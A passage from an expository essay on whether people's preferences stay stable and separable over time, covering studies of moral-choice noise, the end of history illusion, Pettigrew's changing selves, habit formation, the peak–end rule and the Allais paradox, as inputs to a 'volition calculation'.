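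Halevy's experiment also tests whether patience is stable over a short period, because time-invariant students were equally patient on both occasions. Fewer than half were time invariant, but this exaggerates how much the students' tastes changed, because it also reflects small differences and shortages of cash.

Values seem to change more slowly. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* uses two German panels covering 1999 to 2017. People who cared more than others about a value at the start still tended to do so at the end. Even so, about 45% of the variation in answers was within the same person over the 18 years. Only about 5% came from steady changes that differed from person to person, so much of the rest may have been temporary change or noise in the answers.

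Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate real change in people's moral preferences from noise. They wanted to know whether these preferences are stable enough to train AI systems on. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and years of life they stood to gain. Participants took part in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make the repeats hard to recognize. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

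On average, 6% to 20% of these participants' answers to a repeated pair differed from their own more frequent answer, depending on the pair. For example, the figure would be 17% for someone who saw a pair six times and chose patient A five times. This measure combines repetitions within a session with repetitions days apart. Since a session took about 22 minutes, some of the changes came too quickly to reflect new values.

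Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often for pairs they found difficult. But someone with fixed preferences who makes occasional errors would do the same, since a small error is enough to reverse a close decision.

Their second measure is more informative. They estimated how much weight each participant gave to each of the eight features in each session, then checked how often the estimates from two sessions led to the same choices. Agreement fell as the sessions got further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). If the answers varied only because of constant noise, the gap between sessions shouldn't matter. The clearest signs of change come from the 153 participants who were unstable on both measures. When the researchers trained a model on one session's answers, its predictions for these people got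 worse as more questions went by, significantly so for three of the four sessions they tried.

Another 55 participants gave unstable answers but kept roughly the same weights throughout, which looks like noise around a fixed preference. The other 196 gave stable answers and relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them, perhaps because they had worked out what they thought, or because they were tired and taking a short cut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. Distinguishing noise from a change of mind matters a great deal for the volition calculation. Averaging a person's answers gets us closer to her view if they vary because of noise, but may produce a view she never held if she has changed her mind.

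### Whether people foresee the change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people of every age underestimate how much their tastes will change, which would make those changes harder to plan for. In studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, they asked some participants how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they would change over the next ten. They then compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. Twenty-year-olds, for example, predicted less change by the age of thirty than thirty-year-olds remembered since the age of twenty.

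The pattern was the same for personality, for basic values such as security and success, and for favourites such as music, food and hobbies. In a smaller study of 170 people, some said they would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week.

Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the studies relied on people's memories of themselves instead of following anyone over time. Quoidbach and colleagues had already compared their personality results with an American panel that tested the same people twice, about a decade apart. The correlation between the panel's two tests was 0.52. In their own sample, present personality correlated 0.51 with remembered personality and 0.65 with predicted personality. A higher correlation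 means less change, so people seem to remember past change accurately but underestimate future change.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a second objection, which this comparison doesn't answer. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains it with the example of a person who scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion. She expects her score to change by 15 points, but she doesn't know in which direction. Her best prediction of her future score is 50, halfway between 35 and 65, so she seems to predict no change even though she expects one.

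The same problem affects the study of favourites, where people had to say whether each of five favourites would be the same or different. If each has a 40% chance of changing, the best answer is "the same" for all five. A calibrated person therefore predicts no changes, while people ten years older remember two on average. Quoidbach and colleagues had originally collected these answers on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which lets people express some doubt. On that scale, the standardized effect was 0.06, compared with 0.19 for the same-or-different answers. The objection does not apply to one of their follow-up studies, which asked 1,163 people directly how much they had changed or would change as a person and still found the effect.

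Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed two groups of students, one for a year and one for four months. The students underestimated how much their personalities and values would change and, later, how much they had changed. They were especially bad at predicting declines. On one personality measure, students whose scores fell by an average of 12 points had predicted a rise of almost 4, while those who gained 13 had predicted a gain of almost 8. But noise in the answers makes actual change look larger than it is. The general pattern appeared on every measure except a ten-item personality test, which was more reliable than the five-item version.

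The evidence on life satisfaction is more mixed. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, compared the predictions of 2,390 American adults with their ratings nine years later. Only 36% had expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. Quoidbach et al. (2020) had objected that an earlier analysis of the same panel relied on averages, in which one person's rise cancels out another's fall. If we ignore direction, people changed by an average of 0.97 points on an eleven-point scale, more than the 0.82 they had predicted.

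People also seem to underestimate how much personality changes in general. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, found that Americans expected personality traits to change less over a lifetime than almost anything else they rated. In panels covering 166,971 people, average changes in these traits were as large as those in income or life satisfaction, and often larger. But traits and life satisfaction aren't preferences, so neither finding is direct evidence of how well people predict their tastes.

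If someone wrongly expects to love the same band in ten years, the volition calculation can correct that false belief. But even a person who predicts her later tastes perfectly has to decide how much they should count now.

### Arguments about earlier and later selves

Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document. The argument that she should refuse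 goes like this:

1. She made her promise to the young man, and only he can release her from it.
2. A person's identity over time consists in physical and psychological continuity, and the psychological connections can be stronger or weaker.
3. The older man has lost the ideals that the young man considered essential to himself, so the connection between them is weak.
4. We may therefore regard the older man as a different self, and his request does not release her.

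We can doubt the third premise. The older man still has the young man's memories, marriage and probably most of his habits, and it isn't clear that the young man could decide that his politics mattered more than all of these. The conclusion also creates a difficulty for the young man, because if the older man is somebody else, the young man has given away somebody else's inheritance.

The volition calculation can't help the wife. Neither man has to be wrong about the land or the peasants, so giving them both the true probabilities wouldn't change their disagreement.

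Later preferences are also suspect when people come to want only what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster called these adaptive preferences in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because they were out of reach, not because he had learned anything about them, and he neither chose nor noticed the change. Elster argues that a preference formed this way is a poor guide to the fox's welfare, so his indifference doesn't show that he loses nothing by going without.

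In the fable, the fox has a false belief about how the grapes taste. The volition calculation corrects it, and he wants them again. But if he has really lost his taste for grapes, there is no false belief to correct, and the calculation leaves his new preference unchanged. To reject that preference, we would have to consider how he came to have it, which expected utility theory doesn't cover.

Elster distinguishes this kind of adaptation from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning by experience. It is still hard to say which preferences to reject. A woman who fails as a concert pianist may gradually come to love teaching without deciding to. Her preference adapted much as the fox's did, but few people would tell her that she really wants to be a pianist.

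In other cases, the choice itself brings about the new values. The philosopher L. A. Paul's main example of such a choice, in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, is the decision to have a first child. She challenges the rule of maximizing expected utility. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) explains that this rule requires a utility for every combination of an act and a state of the world. A woman deciding whether to have a child must therefore know how good being a parent would be for her. Paul argues that this depends on what being a parent is like, which nobody can know beforehand, so the woman can't work out the utility by imagining the outcome. Even if she could, becoming a parent may change what she cares about most, and she would still have to decide whether to judge the outcome by her present values or by those she would have as a parent.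 Paul concludes that the woman can't make the choice rationally in the usual way, and suggests that she ask herself instead whether she wants to discover who she would become.

A common reply to the first problem is that the person can assign probabilities to the different levels her future utility might take. The volition calculation goes further by assuming that someone can supply the missing facts. But even with a complete account of life as a parent, she would not know which values to use.

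We also can't settle the question by waiting to see whether she is glad afterwards. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a test that allows a government to steer people's choices if they themselves would approve. When the choice changes their values, they may approve afterwards only because of that change. This also weakens one of Yudkowsky's explanations of why Fred wants box B, that he would later wish he had picked it. Later regret is good evidence of a mistake for Fred, because his values stay the same. But even if a parent is glad to have had a child, remaining childless might not have been a mistake.

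### Adding up the selves' utilities

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) proposes taking all of these selves into account by treating a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. As he explains in *Choosing for changing selves I*, he had spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, and came to think of himself as a kind of corporate entity. He rejects the views that a person's utility never really changes, that one of her utility functions is the true one, and that some higher-order function can rank them.

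The group gives each outcome x a utility equal to the weighted sum Σ wᵢ uᵢ(x), where uᵢ is the utility function of self i and wᵢ is the weight of that self. The person then combines the group's utilities with her present beliefs and maximizes expected utility as usual. To adapt the volition calculation to changing tastes, we could put the true frequencies in place of those beliefs and choose the action a with the highest value of

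Σ F(x|a) Σ wᵢ uᵢ(x).

The outer sum runs over outcomes and the inner one over selves.

Suppose a student is choosing between acting and accountancy. She knows that by fifty she will care less about applause and more about a steady income, whichever career she takes. For simplicity, we ignore her past selves and assume that each career is certain to go as expected.

| | Acting | Accountancy |
|---|---|---|
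| Utility to her present self | 10 | 4 |
| Utility to her later self | 2 | 7 |
| Sum with a weight of ½ for each self | 6 | 5.5 |
| Utility to her later self, doubled | 4 | 14 |
| Sum with the same weights after doubling | 7 | 9 |

Her present tastes favour acting, her later tastes favour accountancy, and acting has a slightly higher weighted sum. With only two careers, the one with the higher sum must be the favourite of one of the selves, unless the sums tie. But suppose she could also teach drama, which has a utility of 8 to her present self and 6 to her later self. The weighted sum for teaching is 7, so she should teach, although neither self ranks it first.

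As the last two rows of the table show, doubling the later self's utilities changes the winner to accountancy when only the original two careers are available. Yet it changes none of that self's preferences, even between gambles, because a utility function has no natural unit. Doubling her utilities has the same effect as doubling her weight, so saying that the two selves have equal weights is meaningless until we put their utilities on a common scale. Expected utility theory doesn't provide such a scale for two people or for two selves of the same person.

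One solution is to give each self's worst option a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 1. Acting and accountancy then tie. But this gives a self who barely minds which career she has the same weight as one who minds intensely. The result also depends on options that nobody would take. Suppose the student could also join the army, which has a utility of 0 for her present self and −18 for her later self on the original scales. When we rescale all three careers, acting scores 1 and 0.8 and accountancy scores 0.4 and 1, so acting wins by 0.9 to 0.7 on average.

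We could instead look for something she cares about equally at both ages, such as avoiding a toothache, and give it the same difference in utility for both selves. People often compare their own feelings over time this way, and it may be reasonable. But her choices at each age can't show that she cares about it equally, because they reveal only how much it matters relative to the other things she wants at that age.

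The comparison becomes harder when the student's later tastes depend on her choice. Suppose that actors come to love acting and accountants come to love accountancy, so that her later self gives a utility of 9 to whichever career she has. With equal weights, acting scores 9.5 and accountancy 6.5. If we add 10 to all the later accountant's utilities, her preferences stay the same, but accountancy now scores 11.5, more than acting. Adding a constant made no difference when the same later self judged both careers, because it raised both scores equally. Having a child also changes later tastes, so anyone who weighs that choice in Pettigrew's way needs a common zero as well as a common unit for the utilities of two possible later selves, a parent and a childless person, who will never both exist.

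## Separability across times and goods

The student choosing between acting and accountancy needed only a few numbers, because each of her selves gave each career a single utility. Even one of those numbers is hard to find, because a job has a salary, hours, colleagues, a commute and much else, and she would have to judge all of it together. The usual shortcut is to value each feature separately and add up the values.

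Separability greatly reduces the number of judgments a person has to make. Suppose a job has ten features, each with five possible levels. There are then 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible jobs, and rating them all at one per second without sleeping would take 113 days. Someone who can value the features separately needs only 50 numbers, one for each level of each feature.

### When the value of a whole is a sum

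Additive separability means that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, each assessed without regard to the others. For an option with features x₁ to xₙ,

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ).

We can test for this form by checking a simpler property, preferential independence. A group of features is preferentially independent of the rest if a person's ranking of options that differ only within the group doesn't depend on the levels of the other features. For example, suppose someone would give up $3,000 of salary for an extra week of holiday in a job with a short commute. If salary and holiday are together preferentially independent of everything else, she would make the same trade in a job with a long commute.

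If value is a sum, every group of features is independent of the rest, because whatever two jobs have in common adds the same amount to both totals and doesn't affect which is higher. Gérard Debreu proved the converse in 1960. If at least three features matter to her, and every group of them is independent of the rest, then some sum represents her ranking. The theorem also assumes that her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that any level of one feature can occur with any level of the others.

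Wakker (1991) writes in *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures* that Debreu had to add a further condition when there are only two features. With only salary and holiday, independence may mean only that she always wants more of each, which doesn't determine how she trades one against the other. With a third feature, such as the commute above, the test of independence also covers these trade-offs.

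William Gorman showed in 1968 that if two overlapping groups of features are each independent of the rest, so are their union and their overlap. If we put ten features in a row, it is therefore enough to test the nine pairs of neighbours instead of every possible group, which would take a long time.

### Shoes and wine

The value of a pair of shoes is not separable, because the left shoe is worth having only with the right one. If the pair has a value of 10, and one shoe alone has a value of 0, the same as no shoes, then no separate values for the two shoes can give the correct total in every case.

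When two goods interact, we can treat the pair as a single good. This adds little complexity if we know which goods interact. For example, if the ten features of a job interact only within five pairs, we need 25 numbers for each pair, or 125 in all, still far fewer than 9.8 million.

How much someone values a good at one time can also depend on what she has at other times. Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, imagines someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. She had no wine yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and will have some in nine days. She prefers wine today to no wine today, but she prefers no wine in ten days to wine in ten days.

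A single utility function can describe someone who prefers to have a drink today but not on day 10. Suppose each drink is worth 1 to her, but she loses 2 whenever she drinks two days in a row. If she didn't drink yesterday, a drink today adds 1 to her total, while a drink on day 10, after one on day 9, changes it by 1 − 2 = −1. She will still prefer to skip that drink when day 10 comes, so her preferences are time consistent. They aren't stationary, because postponing both options (drinking and not drinking) by ten days reverses her choice.

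This seems to conflict with Halevy's proposition that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. The drinker seems time invariant, because her basic tastes never change, and she is time consistent, but she isn't stationary. Schwarz's explanation is that she violates time invariance as Halevy defines it. Today she prefers wine now to no wine now, but on day 10 she doesn't, and the definition takes no account of what she drank the day before.

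Halevy says in a footnote that he places no separability restrictions on preferences. Schwarz replies that this is false if his own analysis is right. Comparing one thing at one date with another at a different date, without mentioning anything else, makes sense only if the comparison doesn't depend on what comes before and after.

Halevy's proof needs no separability if we read each option as a whole history in which nothing else happens. But his proposition then excludes almost everyone, including someone who is going to drink wine on day 9. Schwarz's solution is to compare complete histories, including the past. The drinker's preferences are then both invariant and consistent, and stationarity no longer follows. The volition calculation can use her ranking of histories because it never changes, but we can't construct that ranking by asking her about one evening at a time.

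### Habits and addiction

In the wine example, the effect of a glass is over after a day. The effect lasts longer for Stigler and Becker's music lover, whose years of listening make each later concert better. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy developed this approach into a theory of rational addiction. Their addict has a stock of past consumption that grows with use and fades with abstinence. A larger stock makes her worse off but increases what she gains from using the drug now. She foresees both effects when she decides how much to use.

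These made-up utilities for a year of smoking have both features.

| | Smokes this year | Doesn't smoke this year |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't smoke last year | 1 | 0 |
| Smoked last year | −1 | −3 |

Suppose she discounts each year by a factor of 0.6. If she has never smoked, starting and carrying on gives her 1 − 0.6 − 0.36 − … = −0.5. Smoking for one year and then stopping gives her 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Never starting gives her 0, so she doesn't start. But if she already smokes, carrying on gives her −1 − 0.6 − 0.36 − … = −2.5 and stopping gives her −3, so she keeps smoking. Her utility function is the same in both cases, so anyone calculating what she wants has to know her history as well as her tastes.

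Economists have also looked for habits in consumption generally. Their models often assume that people enjoy only the consumption that exceeds some fraction of their past consumption. If that fraction is 0, periods are separable. Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2017), in *Habit formation in consumption*, collected 597 estimates from 81 studies and found a mean of 0.4. At that value, someone who spends $1,000 every month enjoys only $600 of it.

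But the mean combines studies of whole economies, which give an average of 0.6, with studies that use data on households or individuals, which give 0.1. The gap is still 0.5 after Havranek and colleagues control for thirty features of the studies.

Chetty and Szeidl's *Consumption Commitments and Habit Formation* suggests one reason to distrust the higher figure. Some spending, such as rent, is costly to adjust. The paper shows that when households face such costs, and their individual risks are large relative to economy-wide risks, total consumption behaves approximately as if people had habits. If that is what happens, the inertia comes from leases and moving costs, and households' utility functions could still be separable.

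The household figure is therefore better evidence about preferences, and it suggests that preferences over total spending are nearly separable across periods. But a single study's estimate can be far from the average. *Habit Formation and Keeping Up with the Joneses*, a working paper on American credit-card holders, puts the fraction at 0.503 for a household's own past consumption, with a further 0.290 for the consumption of its reference group. Strong habits for particular goods, such as cigarettes, may also not show up in total spending.

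### Improving sequences

The standard model of discounting is additive across periods. It values a sequence of outcomes at Σ wₜu(xₜ), where wₜ is the weight of period t. If the weights fall over time, a person should want her best experiences first. *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1993) found that people often want their best experiences last.

In one study, 95 Harvard students chose between free dinners, and 86% preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of these, 80% would rather have the French dinner in one month than in two, which implies that the first month has more weight. But when the same students had to schedule a French dinner and a Greek dinner, one in each month, 57% put the French dinner second, which implies that the second month has more weight. At least 37% must have given both answers.

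The pattern was the same when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner. Most people eat at home on most nights anyway, so the students were choosing between much the same options as in the question about one dinner, worded differently. If the options are identical, no function of outcomes, additive or not, can explain both answers.

A preference for having the best last could still be additive, because the weights could rise over time. People's preference for spreading their pleasures out is clearer evidence against additivity. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 51 visitors to a Chicago museum to choose between A and B, and between C and D.

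| | Weekend 1 | Weekend 2 | Weekend 3 | Weekend 4 | Weekend 5 | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | French | Home | Home | Home | Home | 12% |
| B | Home | Home | French | Home | Home | 88% |
| C | French | Home | Home | Home | Lobster | 51% |
| D | Home | Home | French | Home | Lobster | 49% |

A and B have the same fifth weekend, and so do C and D. If the weekends were separable, the fifth would not affect the choice, and anyone who chose B would also choose D. Yet at least 39% chose both B and C. These people preferred to have the French dinner earlier when the sequence ended with a lobster dinner.

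Loewenstein and Prelec's model of such preferences adds two terms to total utility. For each point in a sequence, they calculate d, the utility the person would have received by then if the total were spread evenly, minus what she has actually received. The value of the sequence is

Σ u + β Σ d + σ Σ |d|.

Here a positive β is a taste for improvement, unrelated to present bias, and a negative σ is a taste for spreading utility evenly. In an example with three weekends, dinner at home has a utility of 0, a French dinner 1 and a lobster dinner 2, with β = 0.1 and σ = −0.3. If the third dinner is at home, the French dinner is better on the second weekend than on the first, because (0, 1, 0) has a value of 0.8 and (1, 0, 0) has a value of 0.6. If the third dinner is lobster, the French dinner is better on the first weekend, because (1, 0, 2) has a value of 2.8 and (0, 1, 2) has a value of 2.6.

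When 52 museum visitors rated sequences of boring and enjoyable weekends, 77% had a positive β, indicating a preference for sequences that improve, and 67% had a negative σ, indicating a preference for spreading the enjoyable weekends evenly. The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with people's ratings, compared with 0.38 for a discounting model that let later weekends count for more.

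In a direct test of separability, 57 visitors rated sequences that differed in a single weekend, which was either boring or very enjoyable. Under separability, the change should not have affected how each sequence ranked against others with the same weekend in that position. It made a significant difference in 14 of 36 comparisons, 13 of them in the direction the model predicts. For example, a sequence that began with its best weekend and then declined ranked higher when an enjoyable weekend replaced a boring one at the end.

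All of these choices were hypothetical, and because the outcomes ranged from boring to very pleasant, they don't show how people would arrange losses. The preference for improvement also doesn't extend to every reward. *Better is worse, worse is better* describes a small classroom survey in which an overwhelming majority preferred to receive 300 yuan in 26 weeks and 200 in 52 weeks, rather than the other way round. This makes sense, because people can save the money and spread out their enjoyment of it themselves.

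Preferences are partly separable even in Loewenstein and Prelec's model. Suppose someone has a fixed set of tasks for one month and a fixed set of holiday activities for the next. According to the model, she can choose the best order for each month without considering the order in the other. We could therefore work out parts of her ranking separately.

### Remembering an episode and valuing it

People depart even further from adding up the moments of an experience when they look back on it than when they plan ahead, as the museum visitors did. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier study in which participants saw discomfort ratings supposedly given by another person every five minutes. They thought an episode rated 2, 5, 8 was much worse than one rated 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second contains the first plus five more minutes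 of discomfort. The ratings add up to 15 for the first episode and 19 for the second. The peak–end rule, which averages only the worst moment and the last one, gives the first episode 8 and the second 6.

Kahneman and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with people's own pain. They had 32 male students hold a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand and then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 chose the longer one. In a replication without continuous ratings of discomfort, 24 of 37 people did.

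The choice depended on whether the ending felt better. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points on a 0–14 scale, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 split almost evenly.

Results were similar for colonoscopy patients, who rated their discomfort every minute and later judged the procedure as a whole. Their ratings at the worst and final moments predicted these judgements well, but the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, had no significant effect.

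Later research largely confirms this. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak and end of an experience and people's overall judgement of it. Duration had essentially no effect. The average of all the moments predicted judgements about as well, so the peak and end may not be special. But averaging also differs from summing, since adding five milder minutes to the episode rated 2, 5, 8 raises the sum but lowers the average from 5 to 4.75.

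None of this shows that people value pain non-additively. Most of the students in the cold-water experiment said that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false. Kahneman and colleagues regard the choice as a mistake. They doubt that the students would have kept their hands in the water if someone had offered them a dry towel after 60 seconds. If so, the students wanted less pain and misjudged which trial had less, and the volition calculation would correct them and choose the shorter one. (Errors in remembering and predicting what one likes cause a separate problem, because they affect what people tell us about their utilities.)

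A student might also accept 30 seconds of extra pain to have a better memory afterwards. His preferences could still be additive, since the memory is a benefit at a later time. To violate separability, he would have to know how each trial felt, expect the same consequences from both, and still prefer the longer one because of how it ended. Nothing in the students' comments suggested that they had such reasons. Loewenstein and Prelec's results are better evidence against separability, because their participants had the sequences in front of them and didn't have to rely on memory.

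### The shape of a life

Some philosophers think that the value of a whole life isn't the sum of the well-being at each moment, even when nobody is mistaken about what the life contains. In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman compares two lives with equal amounts of well-being. One begins with deprivation and struggle and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. He expects most people to think the first life better. He claims only that this judgement is reasonable, not that it is correct, but additivity would rule it out from the start.

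Dorsey (2015) notes that many philosophers have used such examples against two principles. One is that a life's value aggregates the well-being of its moments. The other, temporal neutrality, is that the date of a good moment makes no difference to what it contributes. Giving up temporal neutrality may be enough to explain the preference for the improving life. Suppose the quarters of the improving life have values of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and those of the declining life 8, 6, 4 and 2. If we weight the quarters by 1, 2, 3 and 4, the improving life scores 60 and the declining life 40, and each life's value is still a weighted sum of the values of its quarters.

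Velleman rejects this explanation. He imagines a politician who knows nothing about his life and can choose to have ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent. But he would care if he learned that the early success led to a sudden decline and the late success came at the end of a slow climb. Velleman concludes that later events matter because they change the meaning of earlier ones.

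His example of two marriages keeps the timing the same. In one life, ten unhappy years end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows. In the other, the couple go through ten equally unhappy years and are then happy together. The argument runs as follows:

1. The two lives contain equal well-being at every moment.
2. If a life's value were the sum of the well-being of its moments, the two lives would be equally good.
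3. The life in which the first marriage recovers is better, because its bad years led to later happiness instead of being wasted.
4. So a life's value is not the sum of the well-being of its moments.

A more recent book chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, rejects the third premise. It defends adding up the good in a life and subtracting the bad, and counts the story only where it affects what the person experiences. On this view, if the two marriages always feel the same to her, neither life is better.

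Trout points out in *Happy Endings and Illusions of Narrative Coherence* that people give heavy weight to how a life ends, as they do with shorter episodes. If the students were wrong about the cold water, we could be making the same error when we prefer the improving life. But this doesn't explain our preference in the marriage example, since both lives end equally well. Also, the students were mistaken about how much pain they had felt, whereas Velleman tells his readers how much well-being each life contains.

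John Broome defends separability by challenging the first premise instead. His 2004 book *Weighing Lives* counts everything that is good or bad for a person at a time as part of her well-being at that time, which can include more than how she feels. If it is good to enjoy something one has worked for, it is good for the couple during their later years together. Suppose the unhappy decade has a value of 3 in both lives. The happy decade might then have a value of 7 in the second marriage and 8 in the marriage that recovered, so the totals are 10 and 11. The order of events still matters, but only because it changes the value of particular times.

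Hersch and Weltman make a similar proposal in *A new well-being atomism*. They hold that the value of a life depends only on the value of its moments and argue that a more general account of momentary well-being can capture what critics say atomism leaves out.

Velleman would reply that the couple's later years are no better from day to day than the second marriage would have been. He also denies that later success can raise the well-being of the unhappy years, because how well off someone was in the past can't change. The disagreement is about whether the success of past efforts is good for someone at a particular time or only for her life as a whole. Her choices can't settle this, since both sides may rank the lives the same way.

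Even if Broome is right, the volition calculation gains little. It assumes additivity in order to value each period without asking about the others. If a decade's value depends on everything that came before, then in a life of ten decades with five levels each, the last decade alone may need 9.8 million numbers. Debreu's theorem no longer applies either, because it requires that any level of one feature can occur with any level of the others. Nobody can spend a decade enjoying a marriage that recovered if she was single in the decade before. The cost is small only when the interaction is short, as with the wine, where we need to know just whether she drank the day before. (Redescription of this kind is also a common defence of the independence axiom.)

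### Gambles over dates

Debreu's theorem is about options without risk, but the volition calculation has to compare gambles. Suppose someone values her health and her career separately when nothing is uncertain. One gamble gives her an even chance that both go well or both go badly. Another gives her an even chance that only her health or only her career goes well. If her utility is the sum of a value for her health and a value for her career, she must be indifferent, because her health and her career each have a 50% chance of going well in both gambles. But she may prefer the second gamble because something is sure to go well. That preference violates none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It only means that her utility function for gambles isn't a sum.

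The same problem arises with dates. In a time lottery, the prize is fixed and the date is random. Suppose a prize has a utility of 100 now and a person discounts it by a factor of 0.9 for each week of delay. Getting it in five weeks for certain has a utility of 59.0. An even chance of getting it in one week or in nine has an expected utility of (90 + 38.7)/2 = 64.4, although the average delay is the same. Anyone who discounts exponentially and maximizes expected discounted utility must prefer the gamble, because each extra week of delay reduces the prize's utility by less than the one before.

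*Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) tested this with real incentives, and almost all participants violated it. One of the paper's two suggested explanations keeps the independence axiom for gambles within a period but relaxes it across periods.

The other approach is to keep ordinary discounting for sure prizes and the expected utility axioms for gambles, but to drop the assumption that a prize's discounted value is also its utility in a gamble. For example, let the utility of a prize be −1/v, where v is its discounted value. Sure prizes stay in the same order, since −1/v rises with v. But the prize in five weeks now has a utility of −0.0169 and the gamble has an expected utility of −0.0185, so she prefers the certain date.

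This second solution violates stochastic impatience, the principle that in an even gamble between a large prize and a small one at different dates, a person wants the large prize to be the earlier one. Suppose the small prize has a value of 50 now and the dates are again one week and nine weeks. With a utility of −1/v, she would rather have the small prize early and the large one late, because that makes the worse result less bad. To work out her utilities, we would therefore have to ask her about gambles over dates, as well as knowing her discount rate and the value she puts on each prize.

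## Separability across possible outcomes: the independence axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require separability between the possible outcomes of a gamble, but they place no limit on how the parts of a life combine into its value. Under the independence axiom, a preference between two gambles stays the same when we mix both with a third, so we can value each possible outcome without considering what else might have happened.

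### Outcomes that exclude one another

Expected utility is a sum over possible outcomes, just as the value of a job is a sum over its ten features. Debreu's theorem can apply here too, if at least three states of the world matter to a person and the sure-thing principle replaces preferential independence. Some sum v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) then represents her preferences, where xₛ is what she gets in state s. If we also assume a strong enough form of state-independent utility, we can write each vₛ(xₛ) as P(s)u(xₛ), where P(s) is her probability for state s and u is the same utility function in every state.

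Adding up values separately is easier to defend for possible outcomes than for goods or times. A left shoe makes a right shoe more valuable because a person can wear both, and yesterday's wine makes today's less enjoyable because the same person drinks both. But if a coin decides whether a traveller goes to Bangkok or Amsterdam, she takes only one trip, so neither can make the other better or worse. Paul Samuelson defended the independence axiom this way in 1952.

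His argument assumes that people care only about what actually happens. But a person may also care about what might have happened, such as a prize she could have had or a chance that went to somebody else. One possible outcome can then affect the value of another, even though only one occurs. The main objections to the axiom start from cases like these.

### Allais's choices

Suppose a lottery has a hundred numbered tickets, and we draw one at random. Allais posed two choices, first between A and B and then between C and D, given here in the dollar amounts that later researchers used.

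| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B because they don't want to risk a guaranteed million. Many of the same people choose D over C because a 10% chance is almost as good as an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large.

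If someone who maximizes expected utility prefers A to B, then

u($1m) > 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

If she also prefers D to C, then

0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides gives

0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m).

This contradicts the earlier result, so no utilities for the three prizes fit both choices. As the table shows, A and B differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where A is the same as C and B is the same as D. So anyone who ignores the tickets on which her options agree must choose either A and C or B and D.

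Economists call this the common-consequence effect, or the Allais paradox. Allais also described a second violation, the common-ratio effect. In a version that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies u($3,000) > 0.8 u($4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 u($3,000) > 0.2 u($4,000), which contradicts the second preference.

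According to Mongin (2017), Allais's argument was about how a rational person should choose, and decision theorists didn't begin to treat the paradox mainly as an empirical refutation until the late 1970s. How often people make these choices therefore doesn't settle whether Allais was right, but it matters to anyone who wants to infer utilities from choices.

### How firm the evidence is

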